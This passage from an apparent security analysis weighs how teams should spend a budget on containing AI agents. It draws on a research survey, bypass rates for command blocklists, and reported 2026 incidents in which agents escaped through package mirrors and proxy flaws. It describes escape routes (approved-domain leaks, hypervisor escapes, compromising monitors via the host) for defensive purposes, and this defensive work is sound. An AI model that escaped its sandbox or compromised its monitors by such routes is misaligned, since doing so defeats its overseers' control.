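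Only one of the 39 papers is mainly about controlling network traffic, and it covers messages between agents, not proxies and lists of approved domains. One other is mainly about recording what an agent did. No category covers tools for shutting agents down, or package mirrors and similar supporting services, which is where OpenAI's agents got out.

The papers that propose defences are also different from the ones that measure failures. One study in the survey collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. An attacker could evade 69% to 98.6% of these lists, depending on the type of bypass. None of the papers on isolation or permissions tested its own defence against those bypasses.

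Rashidi worked alone and did not search exhaustively. Eight of the 17 categories contain only one paper each, which may mean the topics are new or the search missed some work. The gap between isolation and permissions is more certain because it is based on 11 papers that the search found.

Rashidi suggests testing both kinds of defence with SandboxEscapeBench. That would help assess how well they protect the host, but it would not measure leaks through an approved website, because the agent's task in the benchmark is to read a file outside its container.

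### Where to spend a fixed security budget

A team with a fixed budget for containing its agents could start by reviewing the parts it built itself, as Anthropic did before launching claude.ai, or by hardening and patching the hypervisor, kernel and other isolation primitives.

The best reason to start with the custom parts is that nobody else will review them. Google and Amazon already pay people to look for flaws in KVM and Firecracker, so one more team's effort would add little there. A team's own proxy may never have had a reviewer other than its author. Errors in custom parts can also be easy to fix, as the two network bypasses in Claude Code were.

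Code review can still miss a flaw when the reviewer shares the engineers' assumptions. The Cowork engineers thought of an approved domain only as a destination, and a reviewer who did the same could have read every line of Anthropic's proxy without finding the problem.

The main reason to focus on hypervisors, kernels and syscall filters is that their failures can do more damage. A hole in a proxy usually exposes what one agent can already read. An escape to the host may expose other agents, stored credentials and the monitors, so a careful review of a monitor is wasted if the agent can take over the machine the monitor runs on. Updating these components also takes less work than reviewing code, and Arrakis had a known escape flaw in its hypervisor because its patches lagged.

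A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice depends on the model. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of escaping through the custom proxy during a project and an independent chance *h* of escaping through the hypervisor. Its chance of escaping by at least one route is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*). The budget is enough to halve either *p* or *h*.

| Invented figures | Model that cannot find new flaws | Model that finds new flaws in the hypervisor only | Model that finds new flaws in both |
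|---|---|---|---|
| Chance through the proxy, *p* | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance through the hypervisor, *h* | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of an escape with nothing spent | 22% | 52% | 76% |
| After halving *p* | 12% | 46% | 58% |
| After halving *h* | 21% | 36% | 68% |

If the money can halve either risk, the team should spend it on the larger one. A model's ability to find zero-days doesn't by itself justify putting the primitives first, because the model may also find them in the proxy, just as OpenAI's agents found several in Artifactory. The choice depends on whether the model's skill has removed the hypervisor's advantage over the custom parts. Dinaburg's experiment suggests that it can for QEMU on a desktop computer, but the single failed attempt against Firecracker leaves the question open for smaller monitors.

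The calculation treats all escapes as equally harmful, which favours the proxy. It also treats the two routes as independent, although an agent that takes over a kernel may also control a proxy running on it. Finally, it assumes that the agent's chances stay the same after the repair, but an agent that finds one route closed may put more effort into the next easiest.

It also assumes that a team can halve the risk from a hypervisor. Patching alone cannot do that against zero-days, so hardening has to include removing features the guest does not need, moving monitors and credentials to another machine, or adding a second barrier that does not depend on the same code. OpenAI similarly argues that an attacker should have to defeat several independent controls at once.

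A team is right to review its custom code first if its isolation primitives are up to date and properly configured, and its agents are unlikely to find new kernel or hypervisor flaws in the time they have. Most companies that run ordinary coding agents under supervision could meet these conditions. The review should start with the proxy, the permission checks and anything that holds credentials.

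Some teams should instead harden the primitives first. A team that runs agents in privileged containers or on an old hypervisor should fix that before it reviews its proxy's code. A laboratory that tests a model's hacking ability should also start with the primitives, especially if the model can work for days with few safeguards and the monitors run on the same machine.

Neither policy would have caught the fault that started most of the 2026 laboratory incidents, an internet connection that was open by mistake or wider than the task needed. A team can check for this by testing, from inside the sandbox, what the sandbox can reach. METR tells Hawk's users to launch one small run before a large one, and to check what the sandbox may reach before a sensitive test. That check and routine updates take so little effort that they should come before either policy.

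AI may make the choice less stark by reducing the work of review. After the July incidents, OpenAI used its own models to search its most important research infrastructure for vulnerabilities. A small team could do the same with a proxy that no outside expert has examined. Such a search would probably find a mishandled hostname more easily than a mistaken assumption about what an approved domain allows, so the team would still need someone to check what each permission lets an agent do.
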